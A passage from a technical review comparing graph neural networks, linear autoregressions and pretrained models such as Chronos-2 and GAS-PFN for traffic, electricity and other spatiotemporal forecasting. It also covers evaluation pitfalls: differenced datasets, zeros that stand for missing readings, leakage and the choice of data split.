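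The delayed effect caused the worst failures. T-GCN treats a site as one of its own neighbours, so each graph convolution blends the site's reading with its neighbours' readings. This works when both matter at the same lag. But if a site depends on its own last reading and on its neighbours' readings from five steps ago, the network needs separate readings at each of those lags and receives only the blend. It therefore loses information about the site's own past that ARIMA still has. Four of the five networks that blend their inputs this way had average scores between −123% and −139%.

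The repair is a one-line change. T-GCN's convolution multiplies the blend by one set of weights, $\hat A X\,\Theta$, where $\hat A$ includes a link from each site to itself. The new version removes those links and gives the site's own reading separate weights:

$$X\,\Theta_{\text{self}} + \hat A_0 X\,\Theta_{\text{nbr}}.$$

Giving the network separate inputs for a site and its neighbours raised the average score from −133% to 84%, and it adds 96 parameters when the network has 32 hidden numbers per site. STARMA has always had separate coefficients for these. AGCRN also has separate inputs, but it did slightly worse than ARIMA in all three tests, perhaps because it has to learn its graph from only 338 training steps.

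These failures can be small even when the scores are large and negative. In the two-site example, a score of −133% would mean an error variance of 1.21, about 11% higher than ARIMA's.

The published settings also can't be right. The own coefficients average 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.7 and each site's neighbour weights sum to 1, so the total effect is about 1.2. That makes the process grow without limit, but the ceiling calculation requires a stationary process. The actual runs presumably used smaller values. Without them we can't work out how large the ceiling was, so we can use the scores to compare the networks with each other but not to tell how much error a graph could remove.

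### How different are real sites?

Martin and colleagues measured how much real sites differ by dividing the spread of their autocorrelations by the autocorrelations' overall size. For example, if half the sites have an autocorrelation of 0.9 and half have 0.7, this gives 0.12. The value was 0.04 to 0.09 for five of the traffic data sets, 0.22 for the sixth, METR-LA, and 0.41 for the Wikipedia page views in WikiMaths. Sharing parameters between sites should therefore reduce forecast accuracy less on most traffic data than on Wikipedia page views.

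Graph networks had a smaller advantage over linear models on benchmarks whose sites differed more. A regression on four measures of these differences explained 83% of the variation in that advantage, but only 59% after adjusting for the number of predictors. These figures imply that the regression used only about eight data points, too few for a firm conclusion.

### Correcting an autoregression

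Another way to separate the two gains is to forecast each site from its own past with a linear model, then train a network to correct the errors. Martin and colleagues added Graph WaveNet's corrections to the forecasts of their twelve-lag autoregression with Fourier terms. The table shows mean absolute errors over twelve steps, in mph for METR-LA and PEMS-BAY and in vehicles for the rest. The figures for Graph WaveNet alone and STID are the published BasicTS+ scores.

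| Data set | Graph WaveNet alone | Autoregression corrected by Graph WaveNet | STID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 14.59 | 14.38 | 15.33 |
| PEMS04 | 18.80 | 18.46 | 18.35 |
| PEMS07 | 20.44 | 20.21 | 19.61 |
| PEMS08 | 14.67 | 13.95 | 14.21 |
| METR-LA | 3.03 | 3.06 | 3.12 |
| PEMS-BAY | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.56 |

The combination reduced the error by 5% on PEMS08 and by 1% to 2% on the other traffic counts, but not on the speeds. The smaller differences could easily be due to the software, since the scores for Graph WaveNet on its own come from a different program. STID, which uses no graph, still had a lower error on PEMS04 and PEMS07, although its inputs also included the day of the week.

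These traffic results don't isolate the effect of neighbours, because Graph WaveNet's corrections also include nonlinear effects of a site's own past. The smaller data sets offer a better test, because there Martin and colleagues corrected an ARIMA model with Fourier terms using either an LSTM without neighbours or GConvGRU, a graph network that includes them.

Without ARIMA, the graph network GConvGRU had a mean squared error 6% below the LSTM's on Chickenpox and 12% below it on WikiMaths. Most of this lead disappeared when the two networks were used to correct ARIMA's forecasts, because the linear model already accounted for each site's own past. On Chickenpox the error was 0.713 with the LSTM and 0.722 with GConvGRU, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. On WikiMaths it was 0.443 with the LSTM and 0.438 with GConvGRU, a 1% advantage for GConvGRU.

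### Site labels can do the neighbours' work

Neighbours' readings can also help a shared network distinguish two detectors with the same recent speeds. A learned label for each site, as in STID, distinguishes them without neighbours' readings.

Cini and colleagues trained networks with and without both features on five data sets. The next table shows how much lower the mean absolute error was for the best of their four graph networks than for a recurrent network that used no information from neighbours.

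| Data set | Gain from neighbours, no site labels | Gain from neighbours, with site labels |
|---|---|---|
| METR-LA, speeds | 9% | 3% |
| PEMS-BAY, speeds | 7% | 1% |
| Electricity meters | 6% | 2% |
| Air quality, China | 12% | 12% |
| Solar radiation, England | 7% | 8% |

On the traffic and electricity data, about two thirds or more of the apparent gain from neighbours disappeared when both networks had site labels. On the air-quality and solar data, the gain didn't shrink. Pollution and clouds move with the wind, so upwind readings can contain information that a site's own past readings don't.

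On simulated data with strong neighbour effects and different coefficients at each site, Cini and colleagues found that adding information from neighbours reduced a labelled network's error from 0.461 to 0.320, when the lowest possible error was 0.319. The small gains on traffic data therefore aren't simply a failure of graph networks to find a signal.

Older evidence for graphs often lacks this control. *Incrementally Improving Graph WaveNet Performance on Traffic Prediction* (2019) reports an error of 3.06 mph on METR-LA for the original network, 15% lower than the 3.59 mph without graph convolutions. Adding site labels to the graph-free network would probably have closed most of that gap, because labels alone gave the recurrent network of Cini and colleagues an 11% gain on the same data.

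STID, which doesn't use a graph, also beat Graph WaveNet on some traffic data sets but not others. In the original tests by Shao and colleagues, STID's average error was 18.29 on PEMS04 and 14.20 on PEMS08, 3% to 4% below Graph WaveNet's. But in the BasicTS+ scores above, Graph WaveNet was ahead on METR-LA and PEMS03.

Some "graph-free" models still use neighbours. *Do We Really Need Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Forecasting?* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaced graph convolutions with site labels and a simple list of neighbours' recent readings. Its best model matched the leading graph networks on PEMS04 (an error of 19.19 against 19.21) and came close on METR-LA (3.11 against 3.06). Removing the neighbours' readings barely changed accuracy on PEMS04 but reduced it more on METR-LA. The PEMS04 road graph has only 1.1 links per detector, compared with 7.3 for METR-LA, so removing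 neighbours' readings there hardly tests whether nearby traffic is useful.

### Removing and shuffling the graph

A more direct test keeps the network the same and changes only the links. In *How Much Graph Is Too Much?*, Maru, Han and Mamidala (2026) compared a GRU that uses no information from neighbours to the same GRU with a final graph convolution and a gate that sets how much of the result to use. Both models forecast traffic speeds one hour ahead and electricity demand in 52 US grid areas twelve hours ahead. Errors are given as total absolute error divided by the total observed value, in percent, and averaged over three training runs.

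| Links | METR-LA | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.74% | 6.18% |
| Real roads or grid connections | 7.64% | 5.27% |
| Real links rewired at random | 7.56% | 5.36% |
| Random neighbours, same number per site | 7.81% | 5.31% |
| Sites with similar unusual changes | 6.87% | 5.00% |

The road graph reduced the traffic error by 1%, less than the variation between training runs, and a randomly rewired graph did just as well. The real grid reduced the electricity error by 15%, compared with 14% for random neighbours. This improvement probably comes from the overall movement of demand, which almost any group of areas shows, and from the neural network's extra layer and gate.

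The last row of the table shows that the choice of neighbours can still matter. Maru and colleagues built this graph by taking each site's changes from one step to the next, subtracting the average change across all sites, and linking each site to the five whose remaining changes were most similar. On traffic, its error was 11% lower than that of the GRU without neighbours and 10% lower than that of the road graph. Their GRU had no site labels, though, so part of the gain could come from telling sites apart.

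How the network uses the graph mattered more for electricity. With the same grid connections, T-GCN had an error of 10.43%, far higher than with no graph. A final graph convolution without the gate gave 9.21%. Both designs blend a site's information with its neighbours', whereas the gate lets the network keep the site's own summary. This fits the delayed-effect simulation, although the ungated networks' errors varied widely between training runs.

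Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting*, split the gain into more steps. They forecast the next day's load on 500 local power lines in the UK, starting with a separate network for each line. They then shared one network across all lines, switched to the graph network's layers without any links, and finally added the links. They used short training records to make sharing and neighbours as useful as possible.

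| Source of the improvement | 30 hours of data | 10 days of data |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing one network | 84% | 78% |
| Different layers, no links | 11% | 6% |
| Links to other power lines | 5% | 16% |

Adding the links reduced the error of an otherwise identical network by 1% with 30 hours of data and 2.5% with ten days. Rewiring the links while keeping the number of links per line removed about half of the 30-hour gain and nearly all of the ten-day gain. Repeating the 30-hour test with ten different rewirings removed the whole gain on average. On a second data set, covering 319 electricity customers, Campagne and colleagues found that links gave no gain consistently different from zero.

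Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PRELUDE*, tested seven trained networks on traffic counts and air-quality data. Without retraining the networks, they replaced each site's own weights for the other sites with one set shared by all sites. All seven networks kept most of the gain they had got from other sites. One graph network, which chose different neighbours for each site, kept 94% of its gain when it used a plain average of all the other sites instead, so its neighbours were mostly supplying a trend common to all sites.

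The size of that gain is less certain, because Song and colleagues measured it by cutting off the other sites in a network trained to use them. A network trained without neighbours would have learned to estimate some of the common trend from a site's own window. The model Song and colleagues propose estimates the common trend first and then the links in what remains, much like the best graph in the study by Maru and colleagues. Its mean squared error was on average 6% lower than that of the strongest existing method.

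### Where neighbours help more

Two tests of transformers from 2025 suggest a larger role for spatial information. On METR-LA, *T-Graphormer* (2025) reports a 5% higher error one hour ahead when the network no longer receives the distances between sites on the graph. The network still receives data from every site, so this test measures the value of knowing the distances rather than the value of the neighbours' data. In *Towards Scalable and Structured Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2025), removing attention between nearby sites raised errors on the LargeST traffic data by up to 11% to 19%, depending on the error measure. The test didn't include shuffled links, but these effects are the largest found and too large to dismiss. Dense networks with thousands of detectors may offer more useful neighbours than METR-LA, which has 207 detectors.

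Noisy measurements also make neighbours more valuable. Campagne and colleagues simulated noisy temperature readings in which neighbouring sites had correlated true temperatures but independent noise. The graph network clearly beat the same network without links. When they removed the noise, the two performed equally well, which matches the kriging result that noise-free neighbours can get zero weight.

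How much neighbours add also depends on the time between readings. *Evaluating Spatio-Temporal Forecasting Trade-offs Between Graph Neural Networks and Foundation Models* (2025) found that a vector autoregression did well with readings 15 to 60 minutes apart, but that using other sites added little when readings were five minutes apart. A site's own reading from five minutes ago probably reflects most of what has reached it, whereas over an hour, conditions elsewhere have more time to move to the site.

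## Do pretrained forecasting models change the ranking?

All the methods so far need data from the target sites to fit their parameters, but a pretrained forecasting model doesn't. Its developers train it once on many unrelated series. Users then give it recent readings and get forecasts without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. One such model is Amazon's Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025), which has 120 million parameters, about 800 times as many as DCRNN.

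### How Chronos-2 works

Chronos-2 is an encoder-only transformer. It takes past readings and placeholders for the future steps as input and predicts all those steps at once, so its forecasts are direct rather than iterated.

1. It standardises each series by that series' own mean and standard deviation, then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses extreme values. At a detector with a mean of 60 mph and a standard deviation of 10, a reading of 40 becomes −1.44 and a reading of 0 becomes −2.49.
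2. It cuts each series into patches of 16 readings and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A week of five-minute data gives 126 patches.
3. A time-attention layer updates each patch using other patches from the same series. The weights depend on the patches' contents, so a forecast for this morning can draw on earlier mornings.
4. A group-attention layer updates each patch using patches from the same period in the other series of its group.
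5. After several rounds of these two layers, the model returns 21 quantiles for every future step, from the 1st to the 99th percentile. The median serves as the single-value forecast.

The user chooses which series form a group but doesn't supply a graph. Group attention doesn't use the order of the series, so the readings are the model's only information about which detectors are related.

The real data used to train Chronos-2 consist of single series. Ansari and colleagues simulated all the multi-series examples. For some, they generated series from autoregressions, exponential smoothing and Gaussian processes, then linked them with random vector autoregressions. Chronos-2 was therefore trained partly on data produced by the classical methods.

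In an extended version of the paper, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) describe some of the model's practical limits. The training groups had at most 32 series, but groups of up to about 256 still seem to help. The model captures delayed effects best within about 30 steps, or two and a half hours of five-minute data. Like other networks trained on quantiles, it gives no joint distribution across sites and steps.

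### Ten transport data sets

Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues tested Chronos-2 in February 2026 on the nine data sets that Rodrigues had used for HA+LR, the weekly profile plus a regression, and on UrbanEV, which covers electric-vehicle charging in Shenzhen. The table gives mean absolute errors at the longest horizon, except that the Citi Bike and PEMS04 rows are averages over twelve steps and the Seattle row gives root mean squared errors.

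| Data set | Best listed network | HA+LR | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeMSD7(M), 45 min | 3.57 | 3.45 | 2.90 |
| Urban1, 60 min | 2.99 | 3.13 | 2.83 |
| Citi Bike | 1.740 | 1.738 | 1.574 |
| PEMS04 | 19.21 | 20.03 | 18.83 |
| SZ-taxi, 60 min | 4.67 | 3.55 | 2.47 |
| METR-LA, 60 min | 3.60 | 4.02 | 4.72 |
| PEMS-BAY, 60 min | 2.07 | 2.22 | 1.95 |
| New York bike flows, 3 hours | 6.99 | 5.56 | 4.76 |
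| Seattle, 5 min | 4.42 | 3.95 | 3.74 |

Chronos-2 had the lowest error on every data set except METR-LA. Its lead on PEMS04 was only 2%, and its percentage error there (13.6%) was higher than the 12.8% of STG-NCDE, the best listed graph network. On PEMS-BAY, DCRNN had a lower error than Chronos-2 at fifteen minutes (1.38 mph against 1.46), but Chronos-2 was ahead at thirty minutes and an hour.

On METR-LA, Chronos-2's error when forecasting an hour ahead was 31% higher than DCRNN's and higher than the historical average's error of 4.19 mph. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues suggest that complex spatial interactions make this data set harder for a model without a road graph. But HA+LR, which also has no road graph, beat Chronos-2 at all three horizons.

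Missing readings may be part of the reason. *GAS-PFN* (Natter, Vu and colleagues, 2026) notes that traffic benchmarks commonly mark missing readings with a zero. Unless the user flags these zeros, a failed detector looks like stopped traffic. On percentage error, which excludes zero readings, Chronos-2 was slightly ahead of HA+LR at fifteen and thirty minutes and nearly level at an hour.

Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues also checked how often the true value fell between the predicted 10th and 90th percentiles, which should happen 80% of the time. It did so 77% to 80% of the time on most data sets, but only 71% on METR-LA, 64% on Citi Bike and 63% on SZ-taxi. They attribute the shortfalls on SZ-taxi and Citi Bike to frequent zeros.

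### Errors that do not grow with the horizon

Some of the best results look too good, because the error does not grow with the forecast horizon. On UrbanEV, Chronos-2's error (in hundredths) for charging-station occupancy was 1.90 at three hours and 1.89 at twelve. Over the same range, the error of persistence rose from 4.04 to 8.22, and that of TimeXer, the best of the trained networks, rose from 3.83 to 4.88. On the New York bike flows, Chronos-2's error was 4.78 at one hour and 4.76 at three.

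This could happen if the weekly pattern were so regular that the latest readings added nothing. A historical average should then do almost as well, but the UrbanEV results don't include one.

The other possibility is that future readings leaked into the forecasts. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues turned on cross-learning, a setting that puts every series in a batch into one group. They don't say how they filled the batches. If a batch contained one forecast starting at 8:00 and another starting at 9:00, the second input window would include the 8:05 to 9:00 readings that the first forecast had to predict. For the bike data, they also call the second series (pickups when forecasting dropoffs, for example) a "known covariate". In Chronos-2, that term means an input whose future values the user supplies, but Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues say they used values from previous time steps.

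None of this proves a leak, and the errors on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY grow with the horizon, as expected. But the UrbanEV and bike results need to be checked for one before they count as evidence for pretrained models.

### A week of history against twelve readings

Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues gave Chronos-2 the past week of data, or 2,016 readings per detector at five-minute intervals. Graph networks usually receive twelve.

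Natter and colleagues gave Chronos-2 either the last 18 readings or those 18 plus 8,174 older ones from the end of the training period. The two stretches aren't consecutive, so the time of day can jump from 3 a.m. to 8 a.m. where they meet. On METR-LA, the average error over the next hour still fell from 5.74 mph to 4.38 mph when the older readings were added.

On PEMS04, the better of these two versions had an error of 31.26 vehicles per five minutes. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues gave the same model a continuous week of history and got 18.83, also averaged over twelve steps on the last fifth of the record. The studies differ in other ways, such as their treatment of zeros, but the history probably explains most of the 40% reduction in error. Without a usable week of history, Chronos-2 did worse than the plain twelve-lag autoregression fitted by Martin and colleagues, which had an error of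 27.79.

Trained networks also learn from weeks of past data, so the comparison is somewhat less lopsided than 2,016 readings against twelve. Networks that take the time of the week as an input, such as STID, can also apply a weekly pattern.

### Old scores and overlapping data

Many of the competing models' scores are the same old, copied ones that Rodrigues used. Against the newer BasicTS+ scores on PEMS04, Chronos-2's error of 18.83 is about level with Graph WaveNet's 18.80 and 3% above STID's 18.35. On PEMS-BAY, interpolating between the reported horizons gives Chronos-2 an average error of roughly 1.6 mph, close to Graph WaveNet's 1.59 and STID's 1.56. Chronos-2 roughly matches these networks without any local training, which is impressive but not a clear win.

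Public benchmarks may also overlap with pretraining data. Ansari and colleagues list 23 real data sources for Chronos-2, and none of the ten transport data sets is among them. The list includes related data, such as taxi and Uber trips, as well as hourly and daily traffic for 2017 from LargeST. LargeST covers California highways, so it may share detectors with the PEMS data sets. PEMS-BAY also covers 2017, although it records speeds every five minutes.

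A pretrained model can legitimately benefit from training on other traffic data, but not from training on the test period. Ansari and colleagues excluded the test portions of GIFT-Eval, a general forecasting benchmark, from Chronos-2's training data, but acknowledge some overlap with the benchmark's training portions. They also trained a version on simulated data alone. Its errors on three general benchmarks were at most 4% higher than those of the equivalent model trained on real and simulated data, so memorised real data can't explain most of Chronos-2's accuracy on those benchmarks. Nobody has reported this version's scores on the ten transport data sets.

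The following runs would separate the possible causes.

| Possible cause | Run that would test it |
|---|---|
| Longer history | Chronos-2 with 12, 288 and 2,016 readings, against networks with the same readings and time-of-week labels |
| Outdated rival scores | Graph WaveNet and STID retrained and scored in the same software |
| Leaks within a batch | One starting time per batch, with cross-learning on and off |
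| Overlap with pretraining data | The version trained only on simulated data, or traffic recorded after October 2025 |

### Results outside transport

Chronos-2's advantage over ARIMA extends beyond traffic. On the 100 tasks of fev-bench, another general benchmark, Chronos-2's scaled error was on average 27% lower than that of automatically selected ARIMA models. For inflation in 110 German product groups, though, Chronos-2 was only about as accurate as ARIMA when it forecast each series alone, but it did better when it forecast related products together.

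Joint forecasting also helped with respiratory infections in 31 European countries. Chronos-2 beat the ensemble that the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control uses on forecasts more than a week ahead. Across fev-bench's multi-series tasks, however, Ansari and colleagues found only modest gains from forecasting the series together, similar to the small gains from using neighbours on traffic data.

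Training on local data still improved forecasts of river flow in 1,582 German catchments. With the weather as an input, Chronos-2's squared error at the median catchment was 32% of the flow's variance, compared with 10% for LSTMs trained on these catchments. After further training on the same data, Chronos-2 matched the LSTMs.

### Temperature sensors in New Mexico

*Evaluating Spatio-Temporal Forecasting Trade-offs Between Graph Neural Networks and Foundation Models* (2025) gives every model the same eight hours of history to forecast temperature four hours ahead at up to 25 outdoor towers in New Mexico. The table gives mean absolute errors in °C. Chronos is the single-series predecessor of Chronos-2, TimesFM is Google's pretrained model and Moirai is Salesforce's. Of these three, only Moirai processes all the sensors together.

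| Model | 5 min, 8 sensors | 5 min, 25 sensors | 30 min, 8 sensors | 30 min, 25 sensors | 60 min, 8 sensors | 60 min, 25 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 2.48 | 2.57 | 2.60 | 2.07 | 3.37 | 2.23 |
| GRU | 2.16 | 2.46 | 2.18 | 2.11 | 2.98 | 2.71 |
| Transformer | 2.20 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.53 | 2.08 |
| Chronos | 3.84 | 3.44 | 3.51 | 3.32 | 4.04 | 3.92 |
| TimesFM | 6.39 | 6.96 | 22.93 | 21.04 | 22.38 | 21.59 |
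| Moirai | 2.04 | 1.85 | 1.38 | 1.39 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Pretrained models came both first and last. Adding sensors helped the VAR most. With half-hourly readings, it did worse than the GRU and the transformer on eight sensors but better than both on 25. The graph networks were competitive with the trained models but not with Moirai. Their best results included errors of 2.09 °C with eight sensors and half-hourly readings, and 1.98 °C with 25 sensors and readings every 45 minutes. In the second setting, the VAR's error was 1.95 °C and Moirai's was 0.96 °C.

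Moirai's lead grows as readings become less frequent, from 6% over the GRU with eight sensors read every five minutes to 58% over the transformer with 25 sensors read hourly. But its own error also halves, which is odd because hourly readings contain less information than five-minute readings from the same eight hours, and the forecast still covers four hours. TimesFM's errors of over 20 °C look more like a fault in the setup than a forecasting error. The record also lasts only nine days, with two for testing, so this study is weak evidence for any ranking.

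### Giving a pretrained model the road graph

Natter and colleagues published GAS-PFN, a pretrained transformer with 32 million parameters, in October 2026. Unlike Chronos-2, it uses the road graph. They trained it entirely on simulated traffic, so it can't have memorised a benchmark.

GAS-PFN forecasts a detector's readings from the detector's last 18 readings and 32 examples from the training period. Each example shows 90 minutes of readings and the 90 minutes that followed. The model processes these inputs twice, once using only the detector's own data and once using data from up to seven detectors, chosen by a mix of road links and similarity. A learned gate then combines the two results.

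Natter and colleagues compared GAS-PFN with five other pretrained models on six traffic data sets. It had the lowest error in 27 of 36 comparisons, and at 90 minutes it led on every data set except METR-LA. The next table lists its average errors over the first hour alongside the scores for the linear models and Graph WaveNet from Martin and colleagues' audit.

| Data set | GAS-PFN | Chronos-2, limited history | AR(12) | AR(12) + Fourier | Graph WaveNet |
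|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 4.83 | 4.38 | 4.10 | 3.75 | 3.03 |
| PEMS-BAY | 2.21 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 2.07 | 1.59 |
| PEMS03 | 21.51 | 23.22 | 21.60 | 17.08 | 14.59 |
| PEMS04 | 27.16 | 31.26 | 27.79 | 22.01 | 18.80 |
| PEMS07 | 30.81 | 32.76 | 31.54 | 24.52 | 20.44 |
| PEMS08 | 21.35 | 24.15 | 22.42 | 17.90 | 14.67 |

On five of the six data sets, GAS-PFN is within 5% of a plain twelve-lag autoregression that ignores both neighbours and the time of day. Adding the time of day puts the autoregression ahead by around 20% to 30% on the traffic counts, which is large enough to matter even when comparing results across studies. GAS-PFN's advantage is therefore over other pretrained models when they lack a continuous history, not over models fitted to the local data.

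The simulated traffic may limit what GAS-PFN can learn from the graph. Natter and colleagues copy one series to every site, vary each copy slightly and blend it with the neighbours' values from the same time step. With their settings, sites typically differ from the common series by only about 0.2%, and disturbances spread between sites without delay. Combining the two passes still beat using either alone in 34 of 36 comparisons. Natter and colleagues didn't test a shuffled graph, so the benefit could come from averaging similar detectors rather than from the road links.

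GAS-PFN looks more useful where local training data are scarce. Natter and colleagues compared it with SCPT, a network designed to forecast traffic on roads left out of its training. When SCPT trained on 10% of the roads, GAS-PFN's mean squared error was lower on all six data sets, by 35% on average. SCPT generally improved as it trained on more roads. However, GAS-PFN also used older readings from the left-out roads, which a newly installed detector would not have, while SCPT received only the last hour of readings.

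## How should a fair comparison be run?

In a fair comparison, every method gets the same task, information and care, and the researcher checks whether the difference in error is larger than chance would produce. Small departures from this can change which method wins. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected published errors for Graph WaveNet on PEMS04 while building the BasicTS+ benchmark, described in *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*. Every paper used the last twelve steps to forecast the next twelve, yet the errors ranged from 19.36 to 28.15 vehicles per five minutes, and Shao and Wang's own run gave 18.80. The autoregression with Fourier terms, with an error of 22.01, would beat Graph WaveNet or lose to it depending on which of these errors a researcher used.

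### Check what the file holds

PyTorch Geometric Temporal, a standard software library, distributes the Chickenpox and PedalMe datasets as week-to-week changes instead of weekly totals. Martin and colleagues found this in their audit and measured its effect on the data.

Differencing shrinks slow movements and amplifies fast ones. It multiplies the variance of a wave with frequency $\omega$ (in radians per step) by $4\sin^2(\omega/2)$. In weekly data, a yearly cycle keeps only 1.5% of its variance, while the variance of a movement that alternates every week quadruples. A one-week spike becomes a rise followed by an equal fall, so weekly counts of 10, 10, 30 and 10 cases become changes of 0, +20 and −20.

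The chickenpox counts are strongly correlated with their own values up to twelve weeks earlier. The weekly changes in those counts have a strong negative correlation at one week and very little correlation after a few weeks. Four weekly changes, used as a network's input, also don't show whether a region is near the peak of an outbreak or has almost no cases.

The table shows some of the resulting test errors, with the gap between test and training error in brackets. Both columns show mean squared errors on standardised data, so the errors can't be compared between columns. EvolveGCN-O is a graph network whose weights change over time.

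| Model | Weekly counts | Weekly changes |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.550 (+30%) | 0.827 (+29%) |
| ARIMA + Fourier | 0.510 (+31%) | 0.728 (+30%) |
| DCRNN | 0.525 (+9%) | 0.792 (+22%) |
| TDE-GNN | 0.533 (−7%) | 0.782 (−6%) |
| EvolveGCN-O | 0.548 (−12%) | 1.070 (+14%) |
| T-GCN | 0.575 (−4%) | 1.041 (+26%) |

For the eleven graph networks that Martin and colleagues tested, the average gap rose from about −1% on the counts to 20% on the changes. It widened for every network, though barely for TDE-GNN, and narrowed slightly for the two ARIMA models. The ranking also changed. EvolveGCN-O matched plain ARIMA's error on the counts but had a 29% higher error on the changes.

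A persistence forecast predicts zero change, so its squared error on standardised changes is about 1. Six of the eleven networks had test errors between 1.03 and 1.08, so they were probably no better than persistence. Martin and colleagues recommend using the original counts.

Negative values in a file of counts suggest that the data have been differenced, but standardising also produces them. A clearly negative autocorrelation at lag 1 is better evidence of differencing.

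The size of the test set also needs checking. PedalMe's contains at most 60 numbers (four weeks in 15 areas), so one unusual week could determine the ranking.

### Zeros that mean "missing"

METR-LA stores missing readings as speeds of 0 mph. *Graph Markov Network for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Data* (2019) reports that 8.11% of METR-LA readings are missing, compared with 0.003% for PEMS-BAY. *Message Passing Neural Networks for Traffic Forecasting* (2023) reports 8.82% for METR-LA.

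These zeros can account for most of the measured error. Suppose 8% of the test readings are false zeros. A model that forecasts about 60 mph for them and has a mean absolute error of 3 mph on the real readings would have an overall error of $0.92 \times 3 + 0.08 \times 60 \approx 7.6$ mph. A model that learns to forecast zero whenever a detector has failed would score much better without forecasting traffic any better.

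The usual solution is a masked error, which leaves the missing readings out of the average:

$$\text{masked MAE} = \frac{\sum m\,|y-\hat y|}{\sum m}, \qquad m = 0 \text{ if } y \text{ is missing, otherwise } 1.$$

Natter and colleagues set $m=0$ wherever the true value is zero. This works for highway speeds, but a count of zero can be real. *STGAtt* (2025) drops all zero counts because they often indicate road closures or system errors. But a closure is a real event that a traffic forecaster would want to predict. With a separate record of detector failures, researchers could exclude only the errors.

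Masking missing readings in the score still leaves them in the inputs as zeros. If a detector is down at 8:00 and working at 8:15, persistence forecasts 0 mph and the masked error includes a miss of about 60 mph. A network can learn to ignore zeros in its input window, but a linear autoregression can't, so leaving them in puts the simple methods at a disadvantage. *Sequential auditing of connected forecast errors under partial observations* (2026) fills gaps in the METR-LA inputs from earlier readings, which avoids using information from after the forecast was due, and never scores a forecast against a filled value.

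A comparison should train all the networks with the same kind of loss, because in BasicTS+, networks trained on the masked error typically did better than those trained on the unmasked error.

### Match the inputs, or report the mismatch

Researchers can give every method the same history to see which one uses it best, or let each method use as much history as it can handle to see which one forecasts best in practice.

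Giving every method the same input window can be unfair to methods designed for longer ones. *Addressing Spatial Indistinguishability in Spatiotemporal Prediction via Optimal Transport-Guided Masking* (2026) gives all its pretraining methods 288 steps, although the original papers for the competing methods used more. The opposite problem arises when windows differ, as when Chronos-2 gets a week of input and graph networks get twelve readings. Running the comparison with both shared and separate windows would show how much of a lead comes from the longer history.

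Calendar information matters at least as much, since adding the time of day alone cut the autoregression's error by a fifth on traffic counts. If one model receives public holidays as an input, the others should too. For weather, every model should receive the forecast that was available when the prediction was made, because the actual weather was not yet known.

*Beyond Holistic Models* (2026) breaks neural forecasters into components and tests many combinations. Preprocessing, mostly the way the series were normalised, accounted for 66.6% of the explained variation in results, and the network architecture for 8.0%. These shares depend on the components tested, but they suggest that when two networks use different normalisation, the difference in their results may come mostly from the normalisation. Whichever normalisation method they use, researchers should calculate its means and scales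 without data from the test period.

### Choose a split that fits the task

Oliveira, Torgo and Santos Costa (2018), in *Evaluation Procedures for Forecasting with Spatio-Temporal Data*, tested how well different ways of splitting the data estimate a model's future error. They estimated the error from the first 80% of each record, using different procedures, and compared the estimates with the error measured on the last 20%. They used linear regression and random forests to forecast 17 real environmental variables and 96 data sets simulated from STARMA and related models.

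On the real data, ordinary cross-validation, which assigns individual readings to test sets at random, underestimated the error in over 75% of cases. Leaving out whole sites also underestimated it, probably because the training data still contained other sites' readings from the same times. Procedures that kept consecutive time steps together did so less often. Among those that always train on the past and test on the future, a single 80/20 split was one of the two most accurate, although most differences between procedures weren't statistically significant.

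A single chronological split is therefore a reasonable choice if the test period is long enough. On the simulated data, the split became the least accurate of the chronological procedures when the test period was cut from 20% to about 6%.

In a rolling-origin evaluation, researchers can keep the model fixed or refit it as new data arrive, and the choice can affect the ranking. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, forecast daily particle pollution at one station in Elche, Spain. With a single split, XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had 23% to 30% less error than persistence at every horizon from one to seven days. With monthly refitting, XGBoost had 19% more error than persistence at one day and was clearly better only from five days on. Seasonal ARIMA beat XGBoost at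 every horizon.

This isn't a clean reversal, because the single split tested only 2023 while the monthly version tested 2020 to 2023, and only the monthly version included seasonal ARIMA. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, ran a better-controlled version at 425 European stations and 365 in the United States. They used the same three methods and scored both evaluations on the same dates. The table gives the European results. Three methods make three pairs, and two unrelated rankings would disagree on 1.5 of them on average.

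| Change to the evaluation | Pairs ranked differently | Stations with a new winner |
|---|---|---|
| From a single split to monthly refitting | 1.20 | 35.3% |
| Refitting dates moved by 15 days | 0.35 | 4.9% |
| End of training in the single split moved by 1 or 3 months | 0.11 | 0.8% |

Switching from a single split to monthly refitting changed which of the nine methods was best at 60.2% of the stations. A station counts as changed if its best method differed at four or more of the seven horizons.

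The single split in this study was unusually harsh, because training ended about 21 months before testing began at the median European station. Monahan and da Silva report that this delay doesn't seem to be the main cause. They scored forecasts only from the start of each month over two years, so each ranking is based on about 24 forecasts per horizon. When they moved the refitting dates, the rankings disagreed on 0.35 pairs if the test dates stayed the same and 1.08 pairs if the test dates moved too. Changing the test dates altered the rankings almost as much as changing the whole procedure.

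All methods should forecast the same cases. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) checks this in code before calculating any scores. Each method forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses from 48 starting points, which gives 54,720 forecasts. The starting points are a week apart, so these forecasts overlap and cover only 13,642 daily readings. Every starting point is a Sunday, so the next-day score covers only Mondays.

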